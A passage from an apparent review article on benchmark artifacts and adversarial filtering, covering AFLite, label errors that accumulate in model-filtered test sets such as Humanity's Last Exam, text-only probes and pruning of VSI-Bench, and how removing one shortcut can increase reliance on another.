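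AFLite lowered the accuracy of the hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa from 72.0% to 48.5%, removing about 60% of its advantage over a chance level of one-third. The remaining 15 points overstate the artifacts that are left, because the filtered data has many more neutral examples than contradictions, and always answering "neutral" would probably beat one-third. Still, although AFLite made the full task much harder, it did not bring the accuracy attainable from SNLI's best-known artifact down to chance.

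Filtering with a weaker model also made the data harder for stronger ones. Filtering with ESIM lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 13.7 points, less than half the drop from filtering with RoBERTa itself. The effect depends heavily on how closely the filtering model matches the one being tested. BERT and RoBERTa were only 1.3 points apart on the full dataset, but after filtering with BERT, RoBERTa was almost ten points ahead. RoBERTa could still use much of what BERT's embeddings missed, whether by exploiting artifacts or by drawing harder inferences.

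Replacing the BERT filter with the RoBERTa filter lowered RoBERTa's score by another 8.8 points and the human score by another 2.5. The hypothesis-only RoBERTa lost just one point, and the hypothesis-only BERT gained two. The stronger filter therefore made SNLI harder almost entirely in ways unrelated to hypothesis-only artifacts. It may have removed examples with artifacts that involve both sentences. But a filter that keeps the examples RoBERTa's embeddings cannot classify will lower RoBERTa's score whatever those examples contain.

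The drop in partial-input accuracy also varied by dataset. On MultiNLI, the RoBERTa filter lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.2% on the full input and from 60.3% to 44.4% on the hypothesis alone. On QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.7% on the full input and from 63.9% to 59.4% on the sentence alone. The sentence-only model therefore kept about two-thirds of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing.

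### What the stopping rule guarantees

When AFLite stops because too few examples reach the threshold of 0.75, more than a quarter of the linear classifiers tested on each remaining example in the last round misclassified it. This type of classifier therefore can't reliably label any of the remaining examples from these embeddings. A weaker signal may remain. If every example had a score of 0.7, for instance, the loop would stop even though the classifiers were right 70% of the time. When the loop stops at a target size instead, as on ImageNet, even this limited guarantee doesn't apply.

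The rule does not guarantee that the remaining examples will be hard to predict with other classifiers or other embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which a point belongs to one of two classes depending on which circular region it lies in. A linear classifier cannot separate these regions, so they gave 75% of the points extra features that reveal the class. On the version with the most widely separated classes, filtering reduced a linear classifier's score from 83.5% to 50.7%. The score of a support vector machine, which can learn curved boundaries, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

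The stronger model's success is good here because the circles are the real task. In a real dataset nobody knows which patterns are the real task, and a model that can learn curved boundaries can also learn artifacts that no linear classifier detects. After Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter the exam for judges, Haiku's accuracy without the question text fell to 20.4% on the remaining questions, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly.

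AFLite can leave simple artifacts behind. Namjoo and colleagues ran it on TruthfulQA with embeddings of the answers and stopped when 476 pairs remained. Their six-feature classifier, which does little more than count words and negations, still had an AUC of 0.603 on those pairs, compared with 0.715 on random subsets of the same size. It therefore kept about half of its advantage over chance. Audit-Prune lowered the AUC to 0.528, as expected, since it deletes pairs according to those same six features. Unlike AFLite, however, it can only remove patterns that somebody has thought of.

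AFLite also had little effect in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which used it to cut a dataset of tweets labeled toxic or harmless to a third of its size. The correlation between swear words and the toxic label fell from 0.67 to 0.60, while random deletion left it at 0.67. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since insults often contain swear words. But models trained on the filtered tweets still labeled harmless tweets as toxic because they contained particular words or features of African American English.

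AFLite also hardly improved models that identify the order of events in a text. In *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa with AFLite on two datasets and tested it on examples where the usual patterns point to the wrong answer. Replacing ordinary training with AFLite lowered the model's average F1 score from 73.6 to 72.3 on one dataset and raised it from 31.8 to 32.7 on the other.

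### Results on independently built tests

If AFLite removes artifacts, then training on its output should help on tests that don't share them. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on 182,000 examples chosen by AFLite and on 182,000 chosen at random. They kept more examples here than in the 92,000-example benchmark because a model needs enough data to learn the task. They then tested all three versions on HANS and two other collections, without further training:

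| Test | Full SNLI | Random subset | AFLite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, complete phrase or clause | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, word meaning and reasoning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, typos | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

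The HANS rows cover three ways a hypothesis can reuse words from its premise without following from it. For example, "The judge near the lawyers slept" contains the phrase "the lawyers slept", but only the judge slept. Training on the AFLite subset beat training on the random subset by 25 to 38 points on these tests. It also beat training on the full dataset, with a third of the examples. These results are the best evidence that AFLite removes something harmful.

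This evidence has limits. The scores include only examples where the hypothesis does not follow, so a model that had merely become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would also improve. The scores also vary widely between training runs, with standard deviations of about 15 points for the AFLite subset in the third row and for the random subset in the first. The model trained on AFLite's subset was still wrong more than half the time on two of the three kinds of HANS example.

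Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. Models trained on the random subset did better on world knowledge than those trained on AFLite's subset, and the two scored almost the same on text with typos. Compared with training on the full dataset, training on AFLite's subset raised scores by about a point each on logic and word meaning in NLI Diagnostics. It lowered them by 2.7 points on questions about who did what to whom and by 1.5 on stress tests that add irrelevant text. On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote in three rounds to fool models, training first on AFLite's subset beat training first on all of SNLI by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points in the respective rounds. That comparison did not include a random subset.

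For images, Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to keep 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet-A, a separate set of photos that image classifiers often get wrong. Their strongest model, EfficientNet-B7, scored 10.4% after training on AFLite's subset and 8.5% after training on a random one, but 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. Selecting photos with AFLite rather than at random helped, but much less than keeping the full dataset did. They suggest that language models can do without the deleted examples because they have already learned from huge amounts of other text, while these image models learned only from ImageNet.

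Even for language, deleting predictable examples may not be the best way to choose a subset. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande's unfiltered training data and tested it on the original Winograd questions. It scored highest, 87.6%, with the third on which its predictions had wavered most. It scored 86.6% with AFLite's third, 86.0% with all the data and 85.6% with a random third, so AFLite's gain over the random third was about three questions.

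Namjoo and colleagues tested whether removing a cue helps only when the cue would mislead. They trained nine classifiers, each using embeddings from a different language model, to tell true answers from false ones. They tested these classifiers on 131 questions whose false answers contained the negations and hedges typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. All nine did better when trained on Audit-Prune's 476 pairs than on random subsets of the same size, and five did significantly better than when trained on the full dataset. On 131 ordinary factual questions, written without regard to these cues, none of the nine performed significantly better or worse when trained on the filtered data than on the full dataset.

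## Wrong labels, ambiguity and chance failures in filtered test sets

After AFLite filtered SNLI, people also did worse on the remaining examples. A filter that keeps the examples models fail also keeps some they fail because the recorded label is wrong, the question has more than one defensible answer, or the model failed by chance on a question it usually gets right. These examples lower a model's score on the filtered data for reasons unrelated to difficulty or artifacts, so they can make a filter look more successful than it was.

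### How wrong labels accumulate

Suppose 2% of the labels in a test set of 1,000 examples are wrong, and a model gets 95% of the correctly labeled examples right. It fails 49 of those 980 examples. If it never gives the recorded answer to a mislabeled example, it is also marked wrong on all 20 of those. A filter that keeps only the failures leaves 69 examples, 29% of them mislabeled.

A better model fails fewer valid examples but still fails all the mislabeled ones, so the share of wrong labels goes up:

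| Accuracy on valid examples | Valid examples failed | Mislabeled examples failed | Wrong labels among all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | about 10 | 20 | 67% |

If e is the share of wrong labels in the original data and a is the model's accuracy on valid examples, then:

share of wrong labels among failures = e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

If the filter used a perfect model, every remaining label would be wrong. Real shares should be somewhat lower, because models sometimes make the same mistakes as the annotators and most filters keep some examples that the model gets right. But a test set with 29% wrong labels measures performance poorly, since a model that answered every question correctly would score only 71%.

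### Failures that disappear on a second try

Suppose that all the labels are right and that a model answers each of the 1,000 examples correctly 80% of the time, with random failures. In one run it fails about 200 examples. A filter that keeps only those 200 appears to produce a very hard test, because the model's score on them is 0% by construction. On a second try, the model gets about 160 of them right, or 80%. This is regression to the mean. When extreme results are partly luck, a new measurement tends to be closer to the average.

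Another model might also score 80%, but by always answering the same 800 examples correctly and always failing the other 200. It would score 0% on the selected examples every time. One run is not enough to tell the two models apart. Requiring three failures in a row takes more computing but does separate them, because the filter would keep all 200 of the second model's failures and only about eight of the first model's.

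Testing a model only once on each example can also overstate its reliability. A model that is right 95% of the time, independently on each try, gets five tries in a row right only 77% of the time. A model that always fails the same 5% of the examples would still score 95% if five correct tries were required.

AFLite has some protection against chance failures because it averages the predictions of dozens of classifiers. But averaging doesn't help with wrong labels. A model that predicts the right answer to a mislabeled example will be marked wrong every time, just as it would be on a question that is too hard for it.

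### Filtering with 18 adversary models

Phang, Chen and colleagues, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of adversary model matters. They ran their variant of AFLite with 18 adversaries, from very small networks to large versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. They filtered MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then separately trained the same 18 models on the full, unfiltered training data and evaluated them on the filtered tests, so the drops in score come only from the selection of test examples.

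Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. The models scored between 60% and 91% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. With the strongest filters, all the models scored about 35% to 45% on both MNLI and SNLI, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On the two tests of common sense, most models stayed well above chance. The researchers suggest that these tests were harder to begin with, so they had fewer easy examples for the filter to delete.

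Most of the deletions happened in the first round, which usually removed more than half of the examples. This variant deletes every test example above the threshold at once, while the original algorithm deletes them in slices. Deleting them all at once is more likely to reverse a cue, which may explain why the weakest models, oddly, did slightly better on three of the datasets when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak adversaries rely on simple rules of thumb and so leave examples that contradict those rules, which other weak models then get wrong.

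The stronger the adversary, the less the five annotators agreed on the MNLI and SNLI examples that remained after filtering. They agreed strongly on the examples that the filter deleted in the first round, whichever adversary it used. The votes don't show whether the remaining examples are mislabeled, ambiguous or just easy to get wrong, but the trend is what one would expect if wrong labels accumulate as the adversary improves.

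Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain all of the models' failures. Even if the filter had kept only examples on which the annotators split three to two, the average annotator would have matched the recorded label 60% of the time, while the models scored at most 45%.

After filtering, the order of the models on MNLI and SNLI changed with the adversary, especially when the adversaries were strong. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Some of this variation is probably noise. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten points, neighbors are about 0.6 points apart, while a score of 40% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even before filtering, three of the models tied at 92.7% on the full SNLI test.

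Filtering hurt tested models most when they started from the same pretrained model as the adversary. These models usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Chance failures in a single run can't explain this, because the researchers trained the tested model and the adversary separately and averaged over several runs. Models that start from the same pretraining apparently share many of their mistakes, so a low score on such a test partly measures how similar a model is to the adversary.

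Phang and colleagues found a more extreme case in Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose examples people wrote to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. The researchers trained their models on SNLI and MNLI but not on ANLI, then tested them on ANLI. In the second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing. Only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa scored clearly below chance.

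A model that knew nothing about these examples would score about 33%. To do worse, RoBERTa must be making the same kinds of mistakes that the writers had found in the earlier version of RoBERTa. If it were right 25% of the time, you could reject its answer, guess between the other two, and be right 37.5% of the time. A model could therefore use RoBERTa's answers to predict the labels better than chance without being able to draw inferences, so the collection process has introduced a new artifact. The artifact is weak, and exploiting it requires access to RoBERTa or a similar model, but it is a clear case of artifacts being moved.

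### Humanity's Last Exam

Builders of expert-level tests have also selected questions by whether models fail them. The best-known of these tests is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions and tried them on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if all the models answered it wrongly, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed and went on to human reviewers.

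The four models just named still scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The organizers attribute this to randomness in the models' answers, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Part of each score could also come from the more lenient rule for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam. Chance failures therefore seem to be rare here, at least for these models, whereas in the invented example above a second try raised the score from 0% to 80%. The questions were also hard for DeepSeek R1, which had not helped to select them and scored 8.5% on those without images.

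Wrong answers in the answer key are a bigger problem. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only a few atoms of it and that it is probably a solid.

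The review process made such errors likely. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The organizers also offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for the best 550 questions, and co-authorship for any question they accepted. If a question writer's answer differed from every model's, either the question was hard or the writer was wrong, and the question could pass the filter in both cases.

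The organizers responded with their own audits. In a sample of 200 questions from across the exam, they estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert counted as disagreement. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's therefore comes from how each group treats disagreement. The organizers argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the question, and that some answers come from the question writers' own laboratory work and are hard to find in the literature. These points are reasonable, but the organizers were judging their own exam and consulted the question writers before deciding. Even at an 18% error rate, a model that knew every true answer would score only about 82% in these subjects.

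The final error rate could be this high even if the contributors were careful. If the models failed every wrong question and reviewers removed wrong and valid questions at equal rates, an error rate of 3% to 6% among the 70,000 attempts would be enough to produce an error rate of 15% to 30% in the exam.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. More than 668 questions may have had correct answers to begin with. Many revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions come from engineering, the humanities and other fields in which the researchers did not attempt repairs.

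The change in scores better indicates how many errors mattered. Seven models gained roughly 8 to 11 points on the full text-only set, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% on the full set and from 14% to 52% on the changed items. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

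Some of this gain may be circular. The researchers had leading models answer each question eight times and treated strong disagreement with the answer key as one sign of an error. They also used models to suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. This procedure is more likely to catch errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them.

A revised question about speculative decoding illustrates the difficulty. In this technique for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. The question's writer may have meant to ask about practice, and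 may even have preferred that version because the models gave the textbook answer.

Models' confidence is another clue to which questions are faulty. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the revisions. Before the revisions, it was often confident in answers that were wrong according to the key. Checkers could therefore start with the questions that models answer confidently but get wrong, though this often happens on valid questions too.

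### Scoring against the spread of human answers

One defense of adversarial filtering is that examples on which people disagree are useful if the scoring allows for disagreement. Drawing on earlier studies of annotators, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes on these examples and testing whether models can predict the distribution of votes.

Suppose that 55 of 100 people label an example entailment, 40 label it neutral and 5 label it contradiction. Model A gives entailment a probability of 100%. Model B gives the three labels 45%, 50% and 5%. Ordinary scoring counts A as right and B as wrong, but B's probabilities are closer to the human votes. Matching the votes would mean moving 10 points of probability between labels for B and 45 for A.

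This needs many more annotators. With five votes, the estimated share of people who choose a label can easily be off by 20 points, compared with about 5 points with 100 votes. It also works only where the disagreement is legitimate. If most annotators misread a sentence, a model should not have to match their labels. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam have one right answer, however many experts get it wrong.

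### Correcting for difficulty

Another reply is that a low score on a filtered test need not be misleading, because researchers can calculate what the model would have scored on the original one. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, split a model's accuracy by the difficulty of the examples:

R = Σₕ p(h) × R(h)

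Here p(h) is the share of examples with difficulty h, and R(h) is the model's accuracy on them. Difficulty can be measured as the average error of many earlier models on an example. Suppose a model scores 95% on easy examples and 50% on hard ones. If the filtered test is 30% easy and 70% hard, the model scores 63.5%. If the original test was 70% easy and 30% hard, it would have scored 81.5%. Correcting for the change in difficulty also returns mislabeled examples, which tend to look very hard, to roughly their original weight.

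The method requires that the filter change only how many examples there are of each difficulty, so the hard examples in the filtered test must be a random sample of the original hard examples. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues largely met this condition when they built adversarial versions of image datasets by adding their hardest photos. They point out that the original score can't be recovered if examples are selected or written in a more particular way. ANLI clearly violates the condition, because people wrote its examples to exploit one model's mistakes. AFLite probably does too, because it favors examples that are hard for its own adversary. If a filter deletes all the easy examples, the filtered test can't measure how well a new model does on them.

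### Using several adversaries and checking the labels again

Using several adversary models makes a test less unfair to any one of them. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025) treat a question as easy only if seven models from different organizations all answer it correctly with high confidence. They keep a random 10% of the easy questions, which would help correct for difficulty. They also remove near-duplicates and questions that all seven models can answer from the options alone.

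They applied it to three multiple-choice tests and removed between 34% and 69% of the questions. Scores fell, but the ranking of 29 models barely changed. This is a better result than AFLite's, though it is partly a mathematical necessity. Deleting a question that all seven models answered correctly removes one correct answer from each, so only the other deletions can change their order.

The method does not address wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues tried to detect them automatically, without satisfactory results, and warn that filtering may increase the share of mislabeled examples. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the filter kept 31% of the questions. If it kept all the mislabeled ones, their share more than tripled.

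A filter with several adversaries can remove only the examples that all of them get right, or keep only those that all of them get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam mostly used the second rule, which concentrates label errors much faster. Take the earlier test with 2% wrong labels and three models that each answer 80% of the valid examples correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all three fail only about eight valid examples, along with the 20 mislabeled ones. Wrong labels then make up about 72% of what is left, compared with 9% after filtering with one such model. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but adding adversaries still doesn't replace checking the answers.

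Filtering can reduce the number of examples that experts need to check. In the example with a 95% accurate model, they would find all 20 wrong labels by examining 69 failures instead of 1,000 examples. But they would miss any wrong label that matched the model's answer, so correcting only the failures would bias the labels in the model's favor. Experts could estimate this bias by checking a random sample of the model's successes.

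## Filtering with a model that sees only part of the question

AFLite deletes examples that are easy for its classifiers, but an example can be easy for a good reason. Suppose a test includes a photo of two chairs and the question "How many chairs are there?" A model might answer correctly because it counted them, or because "two" is the most common answer to the test's counting questions. If the filtering model receives both the photo and the question, a correct answer doesn't show which of these happened.

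A partial-input baseline that receives only the question cannot count the chairs in the photo. Researchers have used such baselines as filters, mostly for tests of visual understanding, by deleting the questions that a model can answer without the picture. These filters also make mistakes, and would delete the chair question because "two" is a good guess, even though the question is a fair test for a model that receives the photo.

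### Training a text-only model on the test set

The simplest check is to remove the images and see how an existing model scores. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which introduced a visual reasoning test, tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of its 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times, so most of its successes were probably lucky guesses. This check shows what a model can do with what it already knows, but it can miss patterns that a model would learn only by training on similar questions.

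Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show how much training can improve a model that sees only part of the question. They studied VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about the sizes, distances and positions of objects in videos of indoor spaces. Without the videos, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 25.9%, less than the 34.0% it could have earned by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. After training on 10,000 similar questions, it scored 44.7% without the videos. Its score with the videos rose by almost the same amount, from 36.7% to 57.1%, so most of the apparent gain in spatial understanding probably came from patterns that a model can use without the videos.

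Some of these patterns are simple. Just over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In questions about the order in which objects appear, a clock comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include one.

To find such patterns, Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test, which trains a text-only model on the released test set itself:

1. Remove the images or videos and split the questions into five parts.
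2. Train a language model on the text and answers of four parts.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, and give each question x a bias score s(x), the model's confidence in the right answer.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth one once.

Each question is scored by a model trained on other questions in the test set, but not on that question. Training on separate data would reveal patterns common to similar questions, but could miss those that arose when the builders selected this test set.

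A high bias score can reflect knowledge the model had before it saw the test. To separate this from patterns in the test set, the researchers subtract the score s₀(x) of the same model without the extra training:

Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

Suppose the untrained model gives the right height of a refrigerator a probability of 0.70, and training raises this to 0.75. The difference of 0.05 means that most of the model's confidence in the answer was there before training. If training raises its confidence from 0.25 to 0.90 on a question about a clock, the difference of 0.65 points to a pattern in the test set.

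The split depends on the model. If a model didn't know how tall refrigerators are, it could learn this from the test questions, and the same fact would count as a test-set pattern. The subtraction also doesn't show which questions need the picture. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut by whether it makes the picture unnecessary, wherever it comes from, and by that definition both of these questions contain one.

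The researchers also built a simpler version with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It uses features chosen by hand, so they can see which ones matter. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the test average 90 centimeters with a standard deviation of only 3, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size well without seeing it.

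### Knowledge and patterns in four tests

In the revised version of the paper, training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, a test of counting, position and depth in images. The gains in the first version were 31.4 and 33.3 points, so the figures depend heavily on how they are measured. The revision also lists several of the random forest's CV-Bench features that use the right answer to the question being scored, and excludes them from its results. These features may have inflated the forest's score of 75.5% on CV-Bench in the first version.

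The result was different on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, where training lowered the average probability of the right option by 0.7 points. The effect on accuracy is less clear-cut, since accuracy rose from 34.9% to 43.5% in the first version. Both can happen if training makes a model less confident but more likely to rank the right option first. Still, the test-set patterns in MMMU seem much weaker than those in VSI-Bench.

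Even so, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably because its training had covered much of the material. Another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored 49.4% with the images and 42.8% without. When Brown and colleagues deleted the 100 questions with the highest Δs, the 6.7-point gap grew to 7.5, well within the range they got by deleting 100 questions at random. Removing test-set patterns does little to make a test depend on its images if models answer without them mainly by using knowledge from training.

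MMStar, another visual test, had already been filtered with text-only models to remove questions that don't need an image. Training still raised the probe's score by 5.4 points. That gain is much smaller than the one on VSI-Bench, but it suggests that filtering with models not trained on the test leaves some patterns that a trained model can find.

A text-only model can learn far more when it has more training data. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tried and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average.

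### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues use the bias scores to delete questions in a loop they call Iterative Bias Pruning:

1. Run the Test-set Stress-Test on the remaining questions.
2. Stop if no bias score exceeds a threshold τ.
3. Delete a batch of up to b questions, chosen by their bias scores.
4. Return to step 1, unless the total number of deletions has reached a budget B.

The loop resembles AFLite's, including the rescoring after each batch, but its classifier never receives the picture.

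They made the dataset they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, in a pilot study with hand-written filters for each type of question. The first version of the paper wrongly said that it came from this loop. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score without the videos fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with them fell from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

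The revision compares this with automated pruning and random deletion:

| Method | Questions removed | Gap for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random deletion | 54% | 12.4 |
| Automated, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Automated, same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Automated, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
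| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

Random deletion leaves the gap unchanged, so the other methods that removed 54% of the questions must have removed ones with more leakage than average. But automated pruning widened the gap at most about half as much as the hand-written filters did. People who knew how the questions were created apparently found patterns that the random forest did not detect.

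The milder automated run shows that a falling bias score is not enough to measure success. The average score fell steadily as the run deleted more questions, as expected, because it deleted those with high scores. But after 1,000 deletions, the gap for LLaVA-Video-7B had not changed.

The hand-written filters also changed what the test measures. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, whose share of the test rose from 4% to 9%. A model's overall scores on the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable. The change in mix doesn't explain the wider gap, though, because randomly deleting questions at the same rate for each type left the gap at 12.4.

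The benefit was largest for models that had learned VSI-Bench's patterns. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model specialized in spatial reasoning, and by 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. For five models without such training, the change ranged from a 0.5-point decrease to a 2.2-point increase.

### How much leakage remained

When LLaVA-Video-7B answered without the videos, fine-tuning raised its score by 18.8 points on the original VSI-Bench and by 11.7 points on VSI-Bench-Debiased. About 60% of the gain remained, although the filters had deleted more than half of the questions.

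Even that could be an underestimate, because a model trained on the remaining questions might learn patterns that the pruning created. The fine-tuned model had trained on questions with the original patterns, and Brown and colleagues did not run the Test-set Stress-Test again on the pruned dataset.

Developers have nevertheless started citing results on the pruned version as evidence that their models don't rely on shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that two models scored 62.7% and 63.3% on VSI-Bench and about six points less on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and concludes that their improvement reflects real spatial understanding. The drop alone can't show this. LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points before fine-tuning and 8.4 after it, and the fine-tuned version could still get two-thirds of its score on the pruned version without the videos. *SpatialDuet* (2026) makes a more useful comparison,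 finding that its system's lead over an earlier model was about as large on the pruned questions as on the full test. The deleted patterns therefore probably don't account for that lead, though the remaining ones still could.

The choice of probe also affects which questions a filter deletes. The language model deleted 200 questions and the random forest deleted 1,000, but they had only 68 in common, compared with about 39 expected by chance. When the researchers replaced the language model with another of similar size, about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. They conclude that "there is no single correct pruned set".

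A stronger model can also use knowledge that the probe lacks. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU whose builders removed questions that text-only models could solve. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues found that three newer models still answered 45% to 50% of the remaining questions correctly without the images. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess, so a check that uses such instructions can understate the leakage.

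Ovcharov found a similar pattern with text alone. He filtered the judges' exam with Claude Haiku 4.5, then gave 18 other models only the answer options. Some scores reflected a preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but only because it nearly always chose A. After Ovcharov subtracted what each model would score from its letter preferences alone, 14 models had an advantage of at most about three points, while GPT-5.6 kept 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 24.0. Memorization doesn't seem to explain these two large advantages, because Gemini did no better on the questions whose wrong options it could reproduce from memory. More likely, the strongest models know enough law to recognize a correct legal statement.

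One response is to filter with the same models that researchers want to compare. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that at least one of those models answers correctly without the image. On three tests, it left only 23% to 26% of the questions. Lucky guesses could account for much of this loss. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time, even if every question requires its image. Ovcharov's filter reduces the effect of lucky guesses by asking each question eight times with the options in different orders and deleting it only if five or more answers are right.

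B-Clean can also select questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five answer options, the three models scored 62% to 69% before the cleanup and 15% to 23% after it, even with the images. Guessing would give 20%. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned tests only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

Deleting questions also can't correct wrong labels, which are common in VSI-Bench. *ReVSI* (2026) therefore replaces the benchmark's questions, using new measurements of the objects and a more even spread of answers. Cambrian-S scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench but only 49.1% on the new version. The researchers also cut every frame showing the object to be counted, so that the right answer was always zero. Cambrian-S answered zero 1.1% of the time, and never when the video was completely black.

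Always giving the most common answer scored 34.0% on average on the original questions and still scored 31.4% on the rebuilt ones. That score fell from 62.1% to 52.2% on counting but rose from 32.0% to 40.1% on the distance between objects. The researchers had removed distances under one meter because they were too easy to judge from a single frame. VSI-Bench gives partial credit based on relative error, so without the shortest distances, a single typical guess is probably close enough to earn credit on more of the questions.

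## How removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another

Removing an artifact from the training data can make a model worse on some inputs, even when the removal works perfectly. Most datasets contain several artifacts, and a model usually learns several shortcuts from them. One shortcut may lead the model toward the wrong answer on an input while another offsets it, so the model still answers correctly. If researchers then remove the second shortcut, the model relies on the first and gets the input wrong.

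In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named this effect after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

To study the effect, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of photos made by pasting a car onto a background and putting another object beside it. A model has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object next to them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars mostly appear on forest or field roads, next to animals like cows and horses.

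The two shortcuts are independent. Both match the car in 90.25% of the training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

ResNet-50, a standard image network, learned both the background and object shortcuts during training. It scored 97.6% on test images weighted to resemble the training mix, but its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

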